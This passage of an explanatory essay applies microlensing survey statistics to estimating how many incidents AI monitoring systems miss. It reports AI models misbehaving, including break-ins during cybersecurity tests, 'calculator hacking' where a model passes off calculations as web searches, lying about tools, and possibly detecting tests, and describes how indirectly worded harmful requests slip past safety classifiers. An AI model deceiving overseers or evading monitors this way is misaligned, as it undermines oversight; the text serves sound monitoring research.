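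On the mathematics problems, the single threshold flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. The betting methods tended to catch more of them, but much later. Schirmer and colleagues note that the quality of the scores limits how well the monitor can work, and the results on harmful conversations depended mainly on the model that supplied the scores. The single threshold caught nearly all the harmful replies when that model was trained for the task. Every method caught less than 80% on a different dataset scored by a general safety classifier.

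False-alarm limits of 5% or 10% are far too loose for rare incidents. For a limit of one in 10,000, the formula requires at least 9,999 harmless trajectories, none of which may trigger the alarm. A company with millions of records can realistically collect that many, because nearly all of its records are harmless.

Keeping the examples up to date is harder. The guarantee holds only while new trajectories resemble the old ones, and agents keep getting longer tasks. If a company sets its threshold using runs of 50 steps and its agents later work for 500, the monitor has ten times as many chances to err in each run. The company would have to repeat the calibration whenever typical runs get longer, or set separate thresholds for short and long runs.

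## Measuring how many events are missed

Reviewers can check the candidates a search flags by reading them, but this doesn't show how many events the search missed. Astronomers estimate that number by adding artificial events to the data and counting how many the search finds, or by comparing its results with those of a second search. AI companies have begun to do both, but their published tests cover only parts of the search.

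### Planting events in real data

An injection test plants artificial events in real data and then runs the search on them without changing any of its rules. Mróz and colleagues planted theirs in the light curves of real stars, so the events inherited the gaps, bad nights and slow drifts of the real measurements. For each event, their program took these steps:

1. Draw a random peak time between June 2010 and December 2017, an impact parameter between 0 and 1, and a timescale between 1 and about 316 days.
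2. Pick a random star from the survey's database.
3. Draw the share of the light, f, that comes from the lensed star and not from others blended with it. The program used shares typical of objects that bright.
4. Multiply the star's brightness at each moment by 1 + f(A − 1), where A is the magnification from the standard formula.
5. Apply the search's cuts to the altered light curve and record whether the event survives all of them.

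The team planted 800,000 events in each field, or about 90 million in the 112 fields. It planted as many events between 1 and 10 days long as between 10 and 100. Real timescales are distributed differently, but this doesn't bias the efficiency estimates, because the team calculated the efficiency separately for each timescale. But the efficiency at any one timescale is an average over bright and faint stars, so the team weighted the planted events to match the real mix. Too many bright stars would have made the estimated efficiency too high.

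The team also reduced the noise in each planted event to match the star's magnified brightness. Brighter stars have lower magnitudes, and a star of magnitude 19.5 typically scatters by about 10% from one measurement to the next. If a lens magnifies it 100 times, it should look like a star of magnitude 14.5, which scatters much less. Multiplying every measurement by 100 would keep the 10% scatter and make the planted event far noisier than a real one.

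This kind of test starts from finished light curves, so it can't detect events lost by the software that makes them. A fuller test adds simulated events to the telescope's images, then subtracts the reference image and measures the stars again. For the nine fields that OGLE observed most often, that took nearly four months on more than 800 processors. This was too much computing to repeat for the other 112 fields, so the team ran both tests on six of them and compared the results. The optical depths and event rates agreed within 3%, well below the roughly 10% uncertainty in the number of monitored stars, so the quicker test was good enough.

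### Efficiency depends on the kind of event

A detection-efficiency curve shows the share of planted events that the search recovers at each timescale. *OGLE-III Microlensing Events and the Structure of the Galactic Bulge* (Wyrzykowski, Rynkiewicz and colleagues, 2014) reports 3,718 events found among 150 million objects from the OGLE survey's third phase. The efficiency was roughly 30 to 40% for most events, but under 10% for events with timescales below five days.

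One of the cuts explains much of the drop. The search averaged each night's measurements and required at least four high points in a row. OGLE observed a typical field about once every three nights, so four points span about nine days. In an event with a timescale of three days, the star spends at most six days inside the Einstein ring, so the event would rarely pass. Using the typical 35% to count free-floating planets, which mostly cause short events, would badly underestimate their number.

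A company could plot recall against the number of tool calls in the harmful part of a trajectory, which would take the place of the Einstein timescale. A deletion takes one call, while a slow theft of data might take hundreds. Recall might rise with length because the monitor has more chances to catch a long incident, or fall because each step looks more innocent.

### Comparing two searches

The second method uses the overlap between two sets of detections to estimate how many events both missed, so it needs no artificial events. In OGLE's field BLG660, the automatic search and the live alerts had 111 events in common. The search alone found 27 more, and the alerts alone found nine, for a total of 147.

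The alerts caught 120 events, and the automatic search found 111 of those, or 92.5%. If the two miss events independently, the search should also have found 92.5% of all the events in the field. It found 138, so the total is

138 × 120 / 111 = 149

That leaves about two events that both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The random error on the total is also only about two events, so the estimate looks very good.

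The estimate is probably too low, because the two searches used images from the same telescope and so didn't miss events independently. Both were likely to miss an event on a very faint star, or one that peaked while the bulge was behind the Sun. Both found the easy events, and the large overlap makes it look as if few events are missing.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 1,000 events occur, half on bright stars and half on faint ones. Each search finds 90% of the bright events and 20% of the faint ones, and within each group the two searches are independent.

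| | Real events | Found by each search | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright stars | 500 | 450 | 405 | 500 |
| Faint stars | 500 | 100 | 20 | 500 |
| All in one calculation | 1,000 | 550 | 425 | 712 |

Separate calculations for bright and faint stars give the right answer, but a single calculation undercounts by 288 events. Splitting the data like this helps only if the team knows what makes events hard to find and can measure it. It can't account for a group of events that neither search can detect.

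Events that have triggered one search are easier than average for the next to find, and OGLE's third phase suggests that the gap can be large. Its later search produced a catalogue of 3,718 events, of which live alerts had already announced 2,309. There were about 4,000 alerts in all, so the search recovered about 58% of them, but it recovered only 30 to 40% of typical planted events. Some alerts were false or came from unusual events that the catalogue left out on purpose, so the search probably recovered an even larger share of the ordinary events with alerts.

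The estimated total can also be too high. If employees don't bother to report an incident once they know the monitor has caught it, the overlap will be too small.

### What OGLE's alerts showed about KMTNet

A second survey's events can also serve as a test set, with no need to invent anything. Kim and colleagues did this with the events that OGLE had announced in KMTNet's fields in 2015. They grouped the events by the magnitude of the extra light at the peak:

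| Peak magnitude of the extra light | Share that KMTNet recovered |
|---|---|
| Brighter than 14 | 63% |
| 14 to 15 | 91% |
| 15 to 16 | 76% |
| 16 to 18 | 72% |
| 18 to 19 | 61% |
| 19 to 20 | 43% |
| Fainter than 20 | 16% |

The recovery rate falls steadily as events get fainter. It is also low for the very brightest events, which shows that a search can miss even obvious events.

The team's estimate of about 60 avoidable misses helps decide how to improve the search. For measuring a rate, though, all 428 OGLE events that KMTNet failed to find count as missed, including those with data that were too poor and those in unprocessed patches. An AI company that leaves out "excusable" misses when it calculates recall will underestimate how many incidents occur.

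### Anthropic's second scan

Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts after an earlier, narrower scan missed a break-in. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company first used an AI agent to look for cybersecurity tests with internet access, and the agent overlooked a set of them. Staff came across that set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The set contained the last of the four known break-ins.

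The wider scan found all four known cases again and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but four cases make a small test, and a search with 50% recall would find all four one time in 16. The cases also all came from tests built by one outside partner, with the same faulty connection to the internet, and Anthropic knew about them before it began the wider scan. Finding them again shows that the scan could recognise this kind of incident, but its recall for other kinds could be much lower.

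### Synthetic attacks on AI monitors

AI companies also run injection tests, in which they check whether the monitor flags synthetic attacks (made-up transcripts containing harmful actions that a misaligned model might take). GovAI's 2026 study found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had published anything about their offline monitoring of internal agents, and that outsiders could not judge from those publications how well either system works.

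Anthropic's figures cover only the first stage of the search, and a later filter can throw out a flagged transcript before anyone reads it. If the monitor flags 90% of the attacks, the filter keeps 70% of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of the ones that reach them, the whole search finds about 50%. A company that publishes only its first-stage recall omits these later losses, as a survey would if it reported the 94% for field BLG660 but not the 64% that survived every cut.

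Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about the model Claude Mythos Preview, described another test, an attempt to defeat the system that monitors training. Three days after publication, the company corrected the text to make clear that the test covered one key component and not the full system.

GovAI asks companies to publish several numbers:

- the share of model output that they monitor in each type of deployment
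- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- the share of those that reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

The product of the first three is close to what astronomers call detection efficiency. With 25% coverage, the hypothetical search above would find about one incident in eight.

The failures that human reviewers miss are the hardest to count. OGLE's cuts are automatic, so a program can apply them to 90 million planted events, but people make the final decision on candidates from AI logs. To measure how often they miss a failure, the company has to add synthetic attacks to the review queue without identifying them. Even then, the measured miss rate may be too low, because reviewers who regularly find planted attacks may stay more alert than they would if they never found anything.

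The formula for two searches shows why GovAI doubts OpenAI's comparison of its monitor with employee reports. The monitor had flagged everything the employees reported, so the formula gives an estimate of zero missed incidents. It would give the same estimate if the employees noticed only blatant cases and both searches missed the subtle ones. OpenAI could learn more by sorting the employee reports by how hard each problem was to notice and checking whether they include any hard ones.

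### METR's review

In October 2026, METR published an outside assessment of Anthropic's case that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on balance that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had proved effective. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed.

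After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on published recall figures, because an outsider can repeat the arithmetic but can't see which failures the company chose not to describe.

METR's review also has limits. METR called it "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, although it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but kept its conclusions. Anthropic does not seem to have published a separate reply.

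### Recall on requests the model would answer

A test of a monitor that covers the whole search can still be misleading if most of the planted cases would have done no harm. Developers usually test monitors on collections of harmful requests and count each catch equally, even if the model would have refused the request anyway. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) measured recall separately for refused and answered requests.

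Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public collections and prepared a blunt, a direct and an indirect version of each. Language models checked, and human annotators confirmed, that the three versions had the same aim and differed only in how plainly they stated it. Karne then gave each version to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, eight times and counted a request as answered if Gemma complied at least once. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

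Gemma refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in an indirect one. To check whether the indirect versions were milder requests that Gemma was right to answer, Karne had the answers graded against the original aim. For 297 of the 344 requests (86%), two independent graders both found at least one of the answers harmful.

The main test covered seven monitors. Four were language models that classify a request as safe or unsafe from its text, and three used signals from inside Gemma. Karne set each threshold so that the monitor would flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real users. The results for the indirect requests were:

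| Monitor | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% |

Every monitor did worse on the requests that Gemma answered. Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of the blunt requests, which would look excellent on a benchmark, but Gemma refused 635 of the 647 on its own. Gemma answered 340 of the indirectly worded requests, and Qwen3Guard failed to flag about 250 of them.

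Karne traced the problem to how bluntly requests are worded, since both the model and the monitors seem to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. In one experiment, Karne kept the text of the indirect requests the same but shifted Qwen3Guard's internal signals in the direction that corresponds to blunter wording. Qwen3Guard then flagged 100% of the answered requests, up from 26%.

As a result, 15 of the 21 possible pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than chance would predict. A team that compared two such monitors to estimate the total number of harmful requests would usually get too low a figure. Using two together didn't help much. The best pair reduced missed requests from 153 to 108 out of the 344, but it raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.8%. gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 when its threshold was loosened to the same false-alarm rate.

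Training helped more. When Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, its recall on answered requests rose from 24% to 89%.

These monitors classified only the request. A search of stored logs can also use the reply, which may reveal the purpose of an indirect request, so the search could have higher recall. Recall on refused requests is still useful to a company that wants to find hostile accounts, since someone who is refused may try again in softer words. But it should not be included in an estimate of how much harm the monitor prevents.

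Karne counts a request as answered if Gemma complied at least once in eight attempts, so one success counts the same as eight. A company could instead weight each request by how often the model complies, much as OGLE weighted its planted events to match the real mix of stars. For agents, the test should give most weight to attacks that the agent would carry out and that its permissions would allow.

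### Known physics and imagined incidents

Astronomers can plant realistic events because they understand the physics of lensing well, but simplifying the simulation can still bias the result. Earth's motion around the Sun distorts the light curves of many long events, and some of these fail the test of fit to the standard curve. Mróz and colleagues left this motion out of their planted events, so they overestimated the efficiency for long timescales. They could identify the error and its direction because they knew what the simulation lacked.

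Invented AI incidents reflect what their writers imagined. If the same people wrote the monitor's instructions, the monitor will probably do well on these incidents because both reflect the same concerns. The invented transcripts may also be more blatant than real attacks, or too similar to one another. GovAI warns that recall on synthetic attacks is informative only if they resemble real ones, and there are hardly any examples of real sabotage to compare them with. A capable model may also detect that it is being tested.

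Average recall over all the planted incidents is especially hard to interpret. If a monitor catches 95% of planted deletions and 30% of planted data leaks, its average can be anywhere between those two figures, depending on the mix of the two. The company should therefore report recall separately for each kind of incident. For a kind that nobody thought to plant, recall is unknown and could be zero.

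A company can still make its planted incidents more realistic. It could start with a real trajectory and change only the few tool calls needed to cause the harm, which would keep the clutter of ordinary work. The rest of the record must then be consistent with the change. If the agent deletes a folder at step 40, a command that reads a file from it at step 60 should fail. OGLE made the same kind of correction to the noise.

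The company could also have an agent carry out a small sample of the harmful tasks in a copy of the real system, so that the usual software writes the logs. If the monitor's recall is about the same on these runs as on the edited transcripts, the company can use edited transcripts for most of its testing, as OGLE did with light curves. A separate team should choose the incidents without seeing the monitor's instructions.

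Real incidents discovered in other ways, such as through a customer's complaint, make the best test cases because nobody on the monitoring team invented them. The company should run the original record through the whole search before adjusting the monitor to catch that kind of failure, because a test after the adjustment can't show whether the original monitor would have found the incident.

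## Turning detections, or none at all, into a rate

A list of confirmed events isn't yet a rate, because it leaves out the events the search missed. Astronomers correct for these one event at a time. If planted events show that a search finds 25% of events with a certain timescale, each real event it finds with that timescale counts as four. Mróz and colleagues give the formulas for the event rate Γ and the optical depth τ:

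Γ = (1 / (N T)) × Σ (1 / εᵢ)

τ = (π / (2 N T)) × Σ (tE,ᵢ / εᵢ)

Here N is the number of monitored stars, T is the length of the survey, and εᵢ is the detection efficiency at the timescale of event i. The sum runs over every event found. The formula for the optical depth also multiplies each event's term by its timescale, because a star in a long event spends more time inside the Einstein ring.

### One event can outweigh the rest

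For AI logs, the number of trajectories can replace N × T. Suppose a search of one million trajectories confirms three incidents:

| Incident | Detection efficiency | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted database | 50% | 2 |
| Use of a stolen password | 40% | 2.5 |
| Slow data leak | 4% | 25 |
| Total | | 29.5 |

The estimated rate is 29.5 incidents per million trajectories, and the data leak accounts for 85% of it. If the efficiency for leaks were 2%, the rate would be 54.5, and if it were 8%, 17. The random error is also large, at roughly 25, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

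Dropping the leak would give a steadier figure of 4.5 per million, but it would be too low, because the search probably missed other leaks. The company would do better to report each kind of incident separately and work on detecting leaks.

A rate estimated from a few events can be unstable, as OGLE's results for the Small Magellanic Cloud show. According to *Microlensing optical depth, event rate, and limits on compact objects* (2025), an earlier measurement used three events, one of which supplied about 65% of the optical depth. A measurement before that used a single event, which turned out to be a variable star. The latest optical depth is a quarter of the three-event value, partly because it averages over a much larger area.

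### Sixteen events in 20 years

OGLE has a bigger sample from the Large Magellanic Cloud. Mróz, Udalski and colleagues (2024), in *Microlensing optical depth and event rate toward the Large Magellanic Cloud*, searched 62 million light curves from 2001 to 2020. These correspond to 78.7 million stars in the Cloud after corrections for blending and foreground stars. The automatic search found 13 events, and the team found three more by inspecting all 56,358 light curves that had passed the first cut.

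The 13 automatic detections give a rate of one event per 13.5 million stars per year, about 300 times lower than in a rich bulge field. The estimate would have been nearly eight times too low without the correction for detection efficiency.

The events had very different weights. OGLE-LMC-13, with a timescale of seven days and an efficiency of 4.2%, contributes 23% of the event rate. It contributes only 4% of the optical depth, because its short timescale offsets its low efficiency. By the error formula above, the 13 events constrain the rate about as well as nine equally weighted events would.

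Mróz and colleagues left the three hand-found events out of both calculations. One involved a double lens and didn't fit the standard curve, one had a source star below the brightness limit, and one lay in the range of colour and brightness where blue bumpers occur. The team saw no reason to doubt this last event, which had a high, symmetric peak.

Even a convincing event can't be used in the formula unless its efficiency is known. The team measured efficiency by running the automatic search on nearly a million planted events in each field. Nobody inspected the planted events by eye, so the chance of finding an event by hand is unknown. Including the hand-found events would also count some events twice. For example, the team had already lowered its efficiencies by 10% to allow for double lenses, so the rate calculated from the 13 automatic detections partly accounts for events like the one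 that failed the fit.

For the same reason, an incident that only a customer reported doesn't belong in the monitor's rate.

### What a search that finds nothing can rule out

If a search should find μ events on average, and events occur independently, the chance that it finds none is e^(−μ). This chance is 5% when μ is 3. A rate high enough to produce more than three expected detections would therefore give an empty search less than 5% of the time, so the 95% upper limit is

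upper limit = 3 / (units watched × detection efficiency)

With one detection, the 3 becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3. (Incidents that share a cause arrive together, which makes the limit weaker.)

OGLE used this reasoning to test whether dark matter consists of black holes. Gravitational-wave detectors had found black holes heavier than most of those known in the Milky Way. Some physicists proposed that these were primordial, meaning that they formed in the early universe, and that they made up much of the dark matter. In *No massive black holes in the Milky Way halo* (2024), Mróz, Udalski and colleagues calculated how many events OGLE should have detected if all dark matter consisted of compact objects of a single mass:

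| Mass of each object, in Suns | Events expected | 3 divided by events expected | Published limit on share of dark matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 554 | 0.54% | 0.55% |
| 10 | 258 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 99 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 27 | 11% | 11% |

The survey found 13 events, but known stars in the Cloud and the Milky Way should have caused between 12.7 and 20.4, depending on the model of the Milky Way's disk. The limits in the table therefore assume that stars, rather than dark matter, caused all 13. The events' timescales support this assumption, since none was longer than a year and objects of 100 solar masses should cause events with a mean timescale of about 600 days. The team concluded that objects between 0.00018 and 6.3 solar masses make up at most 1% of dark matter, and that objects of up to 860 solar masses make up at most 10%.

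### A dispute about efficiency

In *A critical analysis of the recent OGLE limits*, Hawkins and García-Bellido (2025) argue that the survey places no meaningful limit on primordial black holes. They note that OGLE typically observed a field every three to ten days, while MACHO did so every 1.5 to 3.5 days, and that OGLE searched in only one colour. Many of OGLE's source stars were red giants, which often vary in brightness, so the flat-baseline test may have rejected real events. Blending also distorts light curves, and stars can merge or separate in the images as the atmosphere changes from night to night. OGLE's optical depth is only about a third of what they expect from lensing by the Cloud's own stars, so they conclude that the search is missing events.

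OGLE's efficiency already accounts for some of these problems, because the planted events inherited the gaps and noise of real light curves. OGLE's own model predicts 5.7 detections from lenses in the Cloud, so the claimed shortfall depends on which model is right. The blending objection is harder to dismiss because the team planted events in finished light curves instead of images.

But OGLE expected 554 events if all dark matter consisted of objects of one solar mass, and the limit allows three. Its efficiency estimate would have to be about 185 times too high to reverse the conclusion. Hawkins and García-Bellido also think the Milky Way's halo contains less dark matter than older models assumed, which would reduce the expected number. Mróz and colleagues tried a halo model based on recent measurements of the outer Milky Way's rotation and got consistent limits.

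### No short events among 35 million stars

Surveys of the bulge had found events with timescales of half a day or less. Astronomers usually attribute them to free-floating planets, but some physicists suggested that planet-mass primordial black holes caused them and made up 1% to 10% of dark matter. If so, similar events should occur toward the Magellanic Clouds, where few Milky Way planets lie along the line of sight.

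Mróz, Udalski and colleagues (2024), in *Limits on planetary-mass primordial black holes from the OGLE high-cadence survey*, tested this by observing almost 35 million stars between October 2022 and May 2024, typically every 16 to 20 minutes during observing runs. They found no short events and only one candidate, with a timescale of about 90 days. That count was in line with the 0.5 to 1 event they expected from known stars. If all dark matter had consisted of objects slightly lighter than Earth, the survey should have detected 2,615 events. The team concluded that objects between half the Moon's mass and about 13 times Jupiter's make up at most 1% of dark matter. This ruled out primordial black holes as the explanation for the short events toward the bulge and left planets as the likely cause.

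A second object, with an apparent timescale of 0.1 days, also passed every cut. OGLE had observed its fall in brightness but not its rise, so the team couldn't check whether the curve was symmetric. The star's colour and motion across the sky showed that it was a small star in the Milky Way that had probably flared. If the team had counted it as a short event, the limit would have been about 60% weaker.

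### A monitor with no top-level alerts

OpenAI's monitor for its staff's coding agents raised no alerts at its highest severity in five months and tens of millions of trajectories. Suppose the total was 30 million. The upper limit on the rate of such incidents then depends on the assumed efficiency:

| Detection efficiency | 95% upper limit on the rate | Incidents expected at that rate in another 30 million trajectories |
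|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10 million | 3 |
| 50% | 1 in 5 million | 6 |
| 10% | 1 in 1 million | 30 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 300 |
| Unknown | No limit | Any number |

The efficiency has to include every step, from coverage to the final human decision. (If the 30 million counts only monitored trajectories, coverage is already in that number and shouldn't also be in the efficiency.)

If the efficiency is unknown, it could be zero, in which case the formula gives no finite answer. A company could report "no alerts in 30 million trajectories" either because its agents were safe or because its monitor was broken.

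Even a small injection test helps. If the whole search finds 20 out of 20 planted incidents, its efficiency is at least 86% with 95% confidence, and the 3 in the formula becomes 3.5. If it finds only 10 of the 20, the efficiency could be as low as 30%, and the 3 becomes 10. The injection test and the empty search each have a 5% chance of being misleading, so the combined limit holds with about 90% confidence. This limit covers only incidents like the planted ones. OGLE similarly uses a separate efficiency for each timescale and sets a separate limit for each mass.

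### Forecasting rates before release

A company may want to know a model's failure rate before releasing it, when there are no logs to search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method for this:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
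2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another model grade the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags in each category is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the results.

OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories, including hateful content, invented facts and lying about tools. The sample left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results don't apply to those uses.

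A typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and OpenAI says the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and an observed rate of 35.2, about 21 times higher. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a more accurate forecast.

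In other categories, the simulation predicted a change that the previous rate could not have predicted. Lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 with GPT-5.4, and the simulation had forecast 198. The simulation was more accurate than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 11 of all 20 categories. The team's main statistical test showed no overall advantage for the simulation.

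A larger sample would not have fixed the calculator-hacking forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfectly realistic environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

This is an even bigger problem for agents, because a simulation that let an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm it was meant to predict. The team instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original trajectory, a copy of the code and a database of past tool calls. When a model was then shown a real and a simulated trajectory and had to pick the real one, it was wrong 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

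### What deployment simulation cannot detect

Before examining GPT-5.4's real traffic, the team preregistered a prediction, meaning that it put the prediction on record in advance. It predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. (The team updated its forecasts for known categories after the release, but before looking at the real results.)

The threshold of 0.003% comes from a calculation much like the one for an empty search. The sample contained about 700,000 replies, and the team assumed that its audit would recognise any new misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. A misbehaviour with a rate of 0.00286%, or one in 35,000, would appear 20 times on average and would have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The team allowed for up to ten new kinds, so the chance that at least one would appear fewer than ten times, and so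 might be missed, was at most 5%.

The audit found nothing new, as predicted. But the assumption that it has perfect recall has little support. The main evidence is that the same kind of audit, applied to older data, would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, though that behaviour was fairly common. The 0.003% limit doesn't apply to any kind of misbehaviour the audit can't detect.

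OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million would have less than a 10% chance of including it. Old conversations may also never trigger failures that depend on a new model's abilities or tools. OpenAI therefore still uses adversarial tests and red-teaming for rare, severe risks.

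### Reading more where incidents are likely

Williams and colleagues suggest using stratified sampling to find rarer failures. This means dividing records into groups, reading more from the groups where incidents are likely, and correcting for the uneven sampling.

Suppose a log of one million records contains 100 incidents. The 10,000 records that the monitor scored highest contain 80 of them, and the other 990,000 contain 20. A reviewer has time to read 2,000 records and recognises every incident among them. A simple random sample of 2,000 records has an 82% chance of containing no incidents.

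If the reviewer instead reads 1,000 records from each group, the high-scoring half of the sample will contain about eight incidents. The reviewer read one in ten of that group, so each incident counts as ten and the estimate is 80, with an error of about 28. The low-scoring half will probably contain none. Since each of those records represents 990, the upper limit for that group is 3 × 990, or 2,970 incidents.

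The audit therefore measures the incidents that the monitor scores high but provides little information about those it scores low. Lowering the limit for the low-scoring group to 100 would require reading about 30,000 of its records. A company that reads only high-scoring records cannot set a limit for the rest.

### Estimating how often a model gives a rare reply

Importance sampling applies the same correction to a model's replies. A researcher samples replies from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weights each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

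Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to some request once in 10,000 tries. In 500 tries, there is a 95% chance of seeing no harmful replies. An altered version of the model might give harmful replies in one try out of ten, or about 50 times in 500. If each of these replies is 1,000 times less likely under the original model, each counts as 0.001 of a harmful reply. The estimated rate for the original model is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000.

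Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested this on five open models. They first showed that checking a single reply per request can miss much of the risk. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but over 10,000 tries per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

The team made the altered version by shifting the model's internal signals in a direction that makes it less likely to refuse. Importance sampling then produced estimates that matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and it could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies.

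The method requires access to the model's weights and a judge that recognises harmful replies. The altered model must also be able to produce every harmful reply that the original can, or the estimate will miss some kinds of harm. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason step by step before answering, so the results may not apply to agents.

Each estimate also applies to only one exact wording. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%. To estimate a deployment rate, a company must therefore know how often users send each kind of request. If users sent a request 50,000 times a month and it had a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful reply, they would get about five harmful replies a month.

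*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from statistical physics that combines samples from several altered distributions. The team tested it on a small model that writes children's stories, estimating how often the model produces text that is very hard to read, a safe and easily measured stand-in for harm. They acknowledge that applying it to the largest models will take much more work.

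Another approach needs no access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare outcome by multiplying the probabilities of a series of less rare steps. If one prompt in ten produces a long reply, one in ten of those produces a very long reply, and one in ten of those produces an extreme one, the probability of an extreme reply is one in 1,000. With as few as 200 prompts, the team estimated the chance of excessively long replies from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the team generated the prompts from random numbers, so the prompts don't represent what users write. The paper describes the results as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

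### Correcting for the monitor's mistakes

The deployment-simulation rates are raw flag counts from the graders, which can miss misbehaviour and flag harmless replies. If p is the true share of records with an incident, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, the share q that a monitor flags is p r + (1 − p) f. Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

Suppose the grader for calculator hacking has a recall of 80% and wrongly flags one harmless reply per 100,000. Correcting for these errors would raise the observed rate from 35.2 to about 43 per 100,000 and lower the forecast from 1.7 to about 0.9. The forecast would then be too low by a factor of 49 instead of 21. False alarms add the same amount to both rates, which makes a poor forecast look better than it is.

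Subtracting false alarms doesn't work when they cause nearly all the flags. If a monitor flags 50 records per 100,000, and its false-alarm rate is somewhere between 45 and 55 per 100,000, the estimated number of real incidents could even be negative. It is better for people to read a random sample of the flags, estimate the precision, and calculate

rate = (flags × precision) / (records × recall)

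Suppose a monitor flags 500 of a million records, and a reviewer finds two real incidents in a random 100 of the flags. That implies ten real incidents among the 500. If the monitor's recall is 50%, the estimated rate is 20 per million. With only two confirmed incidents, sampling error alone could put the rate anywhere from about 2 to 70 per million.

The reviewer's mistakes also affect the estimated rate. A reviewer who wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless flags would add about five false incidents to the ten real ones, raising the rate by half. MACHO's list of microlensing events had a similar problem. Mróz and colleagues found that five of its 17 candidates were probably variable stars. Two had brightened again, and three varied with regular periods of 1.5 to 7 days. Removing the five lowers MACHO's optical depth by almost 40%.

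## Failures that arrive together and rates that change

The rate calculations so far assume that events are independent and occur at a fixed underlying rate. Both assumptions work well for microlensing but badly for AI logs.

A typical lens toward the bulge drifts about six thousandths of an arcsecond a year relative to the stars behind it. It would take more than 150 years to reach another star one arcsecond away, so astronomers can infer almost nothing about a star's neighbours from an event on that star. Counts of independent events follow a Poisson distribution, so their typical random error is the square root of the expected number. A survey that expects 100 events in a year will usually find between 80 and 120. Only false alarms come in groups, such as when one variable star contaminates dozens of neighbours.

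Real incidents in AI logs also come in groups. Thousands of conversations may share a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), a faulty tool, a malicious user or a jailbreak copied from a forum. They also all use the same model as millions of other conversations.

### How much information is in a clustered log

Statisticians describe the effect of clustering with a number called the design effect:

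design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of records in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between two records in the same cluster. Dividing the number of records by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent records. With 1,000 records per cluster and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.01, or 10.99. Ten million records then carry about as much information as 910,000 independent ones.

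For rare incidents, a correlation (ρ) of 0.01 between records in the same cluster is strong. If one record contains an incident, ρ is roughly the chance that another record from the same cluster also contains one. At an overall rate of one per million, a ρ of 0.01 makes that second incident 10,000 times more likely than it would be in a random record. A company could estimate ρ from a more common, minor failure. When one record has that failure, it would check how often another random record from the same application has it too, then subtract the failure's overall rate.

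Suppose a search that would detect every incident finds none in the ten million records. If the records were independent, the 95% upper limit would be 3 in ten million, or 0.3 incidents per million. Dividing by 0.91 million instead of ten million raises the limit to 3.3 per million.

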